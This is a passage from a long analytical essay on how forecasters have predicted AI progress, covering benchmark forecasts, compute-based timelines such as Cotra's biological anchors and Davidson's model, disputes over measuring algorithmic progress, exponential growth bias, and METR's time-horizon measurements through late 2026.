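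A rough calculation shows what this defence would require on MATH. Assume that the score rises by a fixed number of points, *b*, each time training compute doubles. The gain in points is then *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*C*/*C*<sub>0</sub>), where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the compute at the start and *C* the compute at the end. The Hypermind crowd expected a gain of 5.8 points by June 2022, and the actual gain was 43.4, about 7.5 times as much. If the crowd was right about *b*, compute must have doubled 7.5 times as often as it expected. At fivefold growth a year, compute doubles about 1.9 times in the ten months between forecast and result, so the crowd must have expected only about a quarter of a doubling, or growth of 20%. If it expected more than that, the score rose more per doubling than it had assumed, and the defence fails.

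The crowd could have expected spending to grow by 20% in ten months, since the XPT superforecasters' ranges implied growth of only 6% to 11% a year up to 2050. But progress per dollar on MATH was almost certainly faster than the crowd expected. Minerva's intermediate scores show that most of the gain came from training on technical text and voting among sampled answers, which cost little compared with getting the same gain from a bigger general model.

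For AI as a whole, the question is open. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering) appeared. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year. Because training compute has grown at about the same rate throughout, ability per unit of training compute seems to have risen faster in the later period. However, reasoning models use more computation each time they answer, which the training figures don't include. A faster trend also doesn't show what anyone had expected.

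Measuring progress per dollar also affects the result, because the price of computing power changes. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. When prices rise, progress per dollar can slow even if progress per operation does not. The result could also change greatly depending on whether spending includes only one training run or all the experiments that led up to it. The most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Anthropic alone was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

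A proper test needs the full cost of the systems that set each record, including failed experiments and the computation used to answer the questions. It also needs a record, made at the time of the forecasts, of how much forecasters expected developers to spend and what scores they would have predicted at other levels of spending. Analysts can still estimate part of the cost years later, but nobody can recover what the forecasters expected or would have predicted.

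### Forecasting the inputs separately

Future forecasters can avoid this gap by dividing the question in two. They first assign probabilities to several levels of spending or compute, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and then forecast the benchmark score *s* for each. The overall forecast follows by weighting:

*P*(*s*) = *P*(*s* | *x*<sub>1</sub>)*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *P*(*s* | *x*<sub>2</sub>)*P*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + …

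Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that next year's largest training run will cost less than $500 million and a 50% chance that it will cost more. Their median forecast for the benchmark score is 40% in the first case and 55% in the second. If the run costs $1 billion and the score is 56%, the forecaster was right about the technology and learns something about companies' budgets. If the run costs $300 million and the score is still 56%, either the forecaster misjudged the score that amount of spending would produce, or developers found a better method.

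Separate forecasts also show limits that a single trend line hides. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped growing while the number and speed of chips kept growing at their median rates since 2018, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Developers might make up the difference by using more chips, but a forecaster would at least know what to watch. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects investment, compute, data, hardware and energy separately and examines what might interrupt each.

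The difference between a forecast conditional on high spending and one conditional on low spending overstates what the extra money buys. Companies spend more when their latest models turn out well, so a year of high spending is also likely to be a year of good methods. Forecasters can reduce this bias by conditioning on spending that companies committed to before they knew the results. Much of that spending is visible in advance, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, roughly what the largest ones now use, takes about two years to build.

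## Predictions of human-level AI from computing power

Since the 1980s, a few forecasters have relied mainly on the growth of computing power to predict when AI will match human beings, which is much harder than predicting next year's benchmark score. If neglect of compute were the main reason people underestimated AI, these forecasters should have done well. They all gave dates earlier than 2061, the date from Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers. But the two most detailed forecasts, from 2020 and 2023, now look too late, largely because the forecasters assumed that algorithms would improve slowly.

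The forecaster starts by estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, *R*, usually by comparison with the human brain. The next step is to project the computation available, which starts at *C* and grows by a factor *g* each year. The number of years until the two meet is

*T* = log(*R*/*C*) / log *g*

If *R* is a million times *C* and compute grows tenfold a year, the answer is six years.

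Early versions estimated when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Later versions count the total operations needed to train a system, in FLOP (floating-point operations), because training takes far more computation than running the trained system. They also allow for algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same ability with less computation. Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by software quality. If better algorithms make each operation worth ten old ones, effective compute is ten times physical compute. The growth rate *g* is then the growth of physical compute multiplied by the rate of algorithmic progress.

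### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the first well-known forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by comparing the retina with computer programs that process images in a similar way, then scaling up to the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In *Robot* (1999), he raised his estimate tenfold and expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040.

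Supercomputers passed Moravec's original figure in the early 2000s, well before the date he had predicted, but nothing like human-level AI followed. A computer as fast as a brain is of little use until someone has trained it, and his calculation left out the computing power that training requires.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, allowed more time for software. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed by about 2020 and that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he had held much the same forecast since 1999, a probability distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028.

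### Biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Scott Alexander explains the resulting report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra asked how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train.

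Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used several biological quantities as anchors. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied the length of the tasks the system would have to learn, from seconds to years, since learning to plan over longer periods takes more training. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during human evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave a median of about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, and then projected spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

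Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor in 2023. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines its target as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson added two feedback loops to Cotra's calculation. In the first, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. In the second, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up that research.

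As Alexander described it, the model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Davidson gave each a range of values, simulated many possible futures, and reached a median date of 2043. In the typical simulation, investors recognise the importance of AI around 2034. Alexander already thought in 2023 that this was much too late. Progress becomes very fast once AI does most of the research, but AI speeds up research only a little before then, so most of the waiting time depends on ordinary growth in compute and algorithms.

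| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec, revised | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Legg | 2011 | 2028 | 17 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |
| Davidson | 2023 | 2043 | 20 |

The dates are only roughly comparable because Moravec's first date is for adequate hardware, Legg's is a mean, and each forecaster defined human-level AI differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, Alexander wrote that most current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Judged against those estimates, Kurzweil's and Legg's simple forecasts look better than Cotra's and Davidson's elaborate ones. This doesn't show that the simpler method was better. Kurzweil, like Moravec, ignored the computation needed for training, so if his date is right,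 it will be partly because his errors cancelled out.

### Which assumptions were wrong

Cotra and Davidson stated their assumptions separately, so readers can check each one. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements of changes since 2020, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's. Both forecasters came close on the falling price of compute and on the growth of spending, which the XPT superforecasters later badly underestimated. Neither allowed for longer training runs. Both assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure by the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute gives growth in effective compute of about 10.7-fold a year.

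Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. This seems to be a slip, because 3.6 is the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox put the growth of effective compute in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold, and the model's settings imply that physical compute accounted for a factor of about 1.9.

The difference is very large over the range that Cotra's report had to cover, from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to her median of 10<sup>35</sup>. If compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, this increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12/log<sub>10</sub> *g* years.

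| Assumption | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original rates | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Measured physical growth, no algorithmic progress | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Only physical growth corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

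Counting from 2020, the original rates give 2050 and the corrected ones give about 2032. Neither date is a serious forecast, since no growth rate stays constant for decades and both models varied growth over time, but the table shows how much each error mattered. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for nearly three-fifths of the gap between the growth rates of 2.5 and 10.7, and physical compute accounts for the rest. Longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have grown 1.53-fold a year, explain about two-thirds of the physical part. Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the largest single error, but correcting it alone would have left the date from Davidson's model about four years too late.

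Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had also lowered the amount of compute that full automation would require, from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the original model had not predicted for systems of that size. The model's interactive version started with a date of 2040 for full automation. The faster growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after considering faster and slower scenarios. The evidence for the lower requirement is much weaker than the evidence for the growth rates, since Crox thought any share of tasks from 1% to 10% was plausible.

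Even forecasters who paid close attention to compute made two of the errors that affected the MATH forecasts, an input error about the length of training runs and a method error about algorithms. If Crox is right about the requirement, Davidson also made a third, a conversion error.

### Why the ImageNet study misled

Cotra acknowledged that her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak, writing that of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, of programs that classify pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The latest model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement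 had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

She then lowered this rate from 1.7 to 1.3. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody had yet built a transformative system to improve on. Progress towards one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between her figure and 3.0, and the rest was already present in the study's estimate.

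The study produced a low figure because it measured the computing power needed to repeat an old and fairly easy result. By 2019 researchers had already made many of the improvements that help a system match 2012 performance, but much improvement was still possible on the hardest tasks AI could do. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent rate of algorithmic progress differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The study also ended in 2019 and covered only images, so it provided little evidence about the language models Cotra needed to forecast.

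Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt, a 2013 study by Katja Grace of six areas of computing, mostly outside machine learning. Its results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Seeing how little evidence had been available made Alexander less inclined to share some readers' suspicion that social pressure influenced Cotra's conclusion. He adds that her date would still have been much too late if she had adjusted the study's figure upwards.

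### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the whole approach was mistaken because the computation in a brain, or in all of evolution, has no known connection with the amount an artificial system needs. He also expected researchers to discover a new kind of method that would make the calculation irrelevant, as the aeroplane did to earlier estimates of what flying would require. Since many people would be looking for such a method, he thought AI would arrive before the 2050s, whether or not through deep learning, a conclusion that has held up better than Cotra's.

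Yudkowsky also compared the report with earlier failures of the same kind, and with "Platt's Law", a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years in the future. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that this does little to undermine the report. The table of forecasts at least partly supports the reply. Kurzweil's and Cotra's forecasts were close to thirty years ahead, but the others ranged from 17 to 41. In 2005, Kurzweil was still predicting 2029, only 24 years away, whereas someone following Platt's Law would have moved the date to 2035.

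David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem with the anchors in a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To convert the brain's computation into a requirement for AI, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet at her own rate of 1.3-fold a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years, and at 3.0-fold they improve more than three billion-fold. Comparisons that give about the same answer throughout such a period cannot show how efficient algorithms were in any particular year.

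The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model obscured the simple assumption that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law is the long-running tendency for chips to become more powerful. Alexander thinks this was the wrong assumption to attack, because AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's Law fails. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the weakest part of the model, relied on one paper about image classifiers.

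Alexander's main answer to Yudkowsky is that no new method has made the calculation irrelevant. Larger training runs have continued to produce better systems at a fairly predictable rate. He sees only one important break since 2020, which came in 2024 when developers began to train reasoning models. He thinks this was too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, and probably not a major cause of Cotra's error.

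This understates the effect of reasoning models. Researchers whose work is listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. According to the same list, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

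However, developers can't replace training with longer answers indefinitely. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models, one trained with ten times as much compute as the other, on difficult science questions. To reach the same score, the one trained with less compute had to write about 14 times as much text. Beyond a certain length, more text brought no improvement. Reasoning models therefore partly support Yudkowsky's argument. They made training compute a poorer guide to ability, but developers still build them by training large language models, and larger ones are still better.

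### Whether algorithmic progress can be measured

The verdict on Cotra and Davidson depends on the figure of 3.0, which is disputed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines an innovation's compute efficiency gain as the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given ability. But researchers rarely train old and new designs at the same scale on the same data, so they have to infer the gain from models that differ in many ways.

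*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that several estimates of algorithmic progress are similar only by coincidence, because they describe different things. Epoch AI has found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. A study of open models arrived at about threefold, but it measured the cost of running them, and much of the fall in that cost comes from training small models on the output of large ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, a figure that may count some hardware gains twice. If a company buys more chips and later fixes inefficiencies in how they work together, the fix can look like algorithmic progress even though the new chips already appear in the figure for physical compute.

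Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on what counts as algorithmic, as the falling cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows. Training the model cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, could match it for $73 with a program called nanochat, a fall of about 600-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly attributes sixfold to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to more efficient use of the chips and eightfold to better data. Progress was about 1.26-fold a year counting only learning algorithms, and about 1.9-fold counting more efficient use of the chips and better data as well. Cotra's figure of 1.3 was therefore nearly right on the narrowest definition, but it was still too low for her forecast, because her model needed to include every improvement that reduces the cost of reaching a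 given ability, including better data.

Some innovations also help large models much more than small ones. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech. They found that most of the innovations they tested had small effects that did not depend on scale. Together, these innovations gave less than a tenfold gain, which was less than a tenth of the total improvement the team estimated up to 2025. Most of that total came from a few changes whose benefits grow with training compute, notably the switch to the Transformer.

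If the Transformer were five times as efficient as the older design at the scale of 2018 and fifty times as efficient at the scale of 2025, researchers who only built larger models over those years would appear to have made tenfold algorithmic progress, or 39% a year. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, Cotra and Davidson overlooked how much more a few existing inventions would improve efficiency as compute grew, rather than a long series of new inventions.

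Another difficulty is selection bias. Analysts usually separate the effects of compute and algorithms by comparing many models of different sizes and dates. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, this method attributes some of the benefit of those algorithms to compute. It then overestimates how much of the improvement over time came from growth in compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies with few chips have the best algorithms, the error is reversed. The second case is plausible. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most effective innovations also worked best at large scale, so this example involves both problems.

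Finally, the computing power needed to match an old model can fall at a different rate from the one at which better algorithms improve the best models. It can fall faster, because developers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on a large one's answers. It can also fall more slowly if the target is so easy that researchers have already found most of the savings, as with AlexNet. A forecast of human-level AI depends on progress in the best models, which is harder to measure because no older model has reached the same ability.

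None of this brings the estimate back to 1.3 for Cotra's purpose, but it makes the division of blame between compute and algorithms less certain than the comparison with Epoch AI's figures suggests. If the benefits of the Transformer grow with scale, some of the three-fifths attributed to algorithmic progress in the table should be attributed to compute.

### Testing which assumption matters

A forecaster can find which assumptions deserve the most work by changing them one at a time. In Cotra's report, a tenfold error in the compute that AI requires moves the date by 1/log<sub>10</sub> *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The date moves by 2.5 years if *g* is 2.5, and by about one year if *g* is 10.7. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold a year, while keeping the original growth rate of physical compute, makes the date 14 years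 earlier. Yet much of the argument about the report concerned the biological anchors, and Cotra had spent the least time on algorithms.

Growth rates also need probability distributions. Cotra gave one for the compute requirement, but used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the rate at which compute got cheaper, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out. He thought this made the model overconfident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed, though he had two more years of data. If she had instead given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0-fold a year, with physical compute growing 1.9-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken until about 2050, 2044 or 2036. The forecast would have put a one-in-three chance on the mid-2030s, even though its middle date was only six years earlier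 than 2050.

The two studies that Cotra knew of in 2020 implied rates from about 1.3 to 1.9, so a distribution fitted to them would still have been too narrow to include 3.0. Including it would have taken some imagination, because she would have had to allow for the possibility that evidence from image classifiers and older software was a poor guide to language models.

Forecasts should not treat the rates as independent either. If training runs stop getting longer, physical compute might grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With algorithmic progress still at 3.0-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.2-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years. But in the extreme case where all the measured algorithmic progress comes from the greater scale of training, slower growth in compute would also reduce algorithmic progress, to about 2.1-fold a year. Effective compute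 would then grow only 5.1-fold a year, and the same increase would take 17 years.

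## Straight-line extrapolation of exponential trends

Cotra and Davidson both expected compute and algorithms to improve exponentially, and their dates look late because they set some of the growth rates too low. A cruder mistake would be to extrapolate exponential growth as a straight line. This can mean at least three different errors, and correcting one can make another worse.

Forecasters make an *additive error* when they add a fixed amount each year to a quantity that grows by a constant factor. If a company's spending rose from $10 million to $30 million in one year, adding another $20 million gives a forecast of $50 million for the following year, while tripling it again gives $90 million.

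A *ceiling error*, which comes from ignoring that a test score cannot exceed 100%, can make a forecast too low or too high. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The usual model is the logistic curve, in which the odds of a correct answer, *s*/(1 − *s*) for a score *s*, grow by a constant factor each year. If the odds double every year, a score of 7% rises to 13%, 23%, 38%, 55%, 71%, 83% and then 91%. A straight line through the first two scores reaches only 50% by the seventh year, while a line through 38% and 55% has passed 100% by then.

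In a *stale-rate error*, the forecaster compounds growth correctly but uses an outdated growth rate. A quantity that starts at *H*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months reaches *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> after *t* months. The forecast is too low if *d* has since shortened.

### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth *exponential growth bias*. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's founding experiments, published in 1975, people saw exponential series as numbers or graphs and extended them by intuition. Each value was *e*<sup>*b*</sup> times the one before. A follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, reports that people answered as if the factor were *αe*<sup>*βb*</sup>, with *α* at or just above 1 and *β* typically below 0.2, so they usually took account of less than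 a fifth of the exponent.

For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would answer about 400. A straight line through the last two values would give about 610, so people can underestimate growth by more than straight-line extrapolation would.

The follow-up study found that showing people more of the series did not help. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found a much weaker bias when the numbers fell instead of rising, as when a forecaster looks at the price of a computation instead of how many computations a dollar buys. About a quarter of the people who saw the falling series as numbers answered correctly.

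However, intuitive caution is sometimes right. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the exponential processes they discuss eventually reach a limit, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. The people in the early experiments also had only a series of numbers and their intuition, whereas professional forecasters can use a calculator and usually have reasons to expect growth to slow.

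### Additive and ceiling errors in AI forecasts

The XPT forecasts of training costs look most like the laboratory result. Costs had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the superforecasters' medians implied growth of about 9% a year up to 2050. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a tenth of the earlier growth rate, which is within the range that Wagenaar and Sagaria found. But 2.4-fold annual growth could not have continued until 2050, and some superforecasters thought the growth had already stopped. In the AI revenue survey, the many participants who expected revenue to double or triple were thinking in multiples but chose multiples that were too small.

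The Hypermind crowd underestimated progress on MATH because it did not foresee the jump by June 2022, not because of an additive or a ceiling error. Its forecasts rose from 12.7% for 2022 to 52% for 2025, following a sensible curve that was close to logistic rather than a straight line. On that curve, the odds of a correct answer would rise between 1.7-fold and 2.4-fold from each date to the next. The actual odds rose almost 14-fold by June 2022 and then 2.3-fold over the following year, so the crowd's rate was reasonable for the second year.

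When ceiling errors do appear, they have often made forecasts too high. Steinhardt's forecast of MATH for June 2023 would have been far too high if he had extended the trend in a straight line instead of assuming that progress would slow. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the record jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast.

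In the XPT, individual participants failed to beat a rule that simply continued the trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the medians beat the rule. This is weak evidence that forecasters should have continued the trend for AI, because the comparison averages over 38 questions on many subjects and does not show how well the rule did on AI alone.

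On MATH, the rule's forecast would have depended entirely on when it was made. In mid-June 2022 the record had not moved since the benchmark appeared, so the rule would have predicted no change. By 1 July the record had risen by an average of 2.9 points a month, and extending that rise would have taken the score past 100% before the end of 2023.

There is a more basic problem with using benchmark scores to test whether forecasters extend exponential trends as straight lines. Forecasters can make this error only if the quantity really grows exponentially, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps in a score need not be equal steps in ability, so progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another.

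### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure that grows exponentially, called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

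*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the length at which *p* is 0.8, is several times shorter.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a human, and the AI is usually faster. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't apply to all two-hour work, because the test tasks are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and the human testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

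METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. But the doubling time seems to have shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, calculated after METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026.

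The statistician William Fithian has questioned whether equal multiples of the time horizon are equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This difference does not explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by the time OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025.

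### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from five hours, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of hours each year | 8.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Double every 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Double every 3.5 months | 54 hours | 580 hours |

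The first row assumes that the horizon was 1.5 hours a year earlier, as a seven-month doubling time implies. A straight-line forecast for one year ahead is about half of what the old exponential trend gives. If the new rate applies, that same forecast is less than a third of the right answer.

Cotra, who later joined METR, knew that the trend might have sped up, and raised her median from somewhat under 20 hours to 24. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Starting from five hours, her median implies a doubling time of 5.3 months. Her 80th percentile implies four months, so she gave only a one-in-five chance to faster growth than that, although Greenblatt had already estimated a doubling time of 4.4 months for 2025, which would give 33 hours.

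Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the old rate, it would reach about 32 hours by the end of the year, already well above her median forecast. She now guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

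The evidence for such a large revision was thin. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Todd pointed out that the result was only slightly above the recent trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%. If the true horizon had been 5.3 hours, it would have reached only 14 hours by December at the old growth rate.

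### The expert panel

A larger group made a similar forecast a few months later. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median was only 10% higher than that, with more than seven months of the year left.

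The experts' and superforecasters' medians both imply a doubling time of about seven months, almost exactly the old rate. A 3.5-month doubling time would have given a forecast of nearly eight hours. This is good evidence that the forecasters used an outdated rate, though part of the surprise came from the starting figure. METR takes at least a week or two to test a model and often longer to publish the result, so the best measured model is not always the best one in use.

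The panel's longer-range answers suggest an error closer to additive. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December 2026 would reach eight hours in late 2028, so the median expert expected even slower progress than a straight line implies. However, medians from two separate questions may not describe a single path, and some panellists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

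### The newest figures

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at about Cotra's original 80th percentile and well below the 100 hours of her revision. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks, but it suggests that she first adjusted too little and then too much.

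Anthropic may be improving its models faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence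 that METR found most informative.

The faster rate may apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where developers have trained reasoning models on answers that a computer can check. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, though it had little earlier data for comparison. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

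Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that extrapolating METR's measure would put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. His comparisons with internal company data imply horizons on employees' real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and he finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. However, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, a forecaster who extends METR's trend is forecasting performance on well-specified software tasks, and needs separate evidence about other work.

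### Forecasting with an uncertain growth rate

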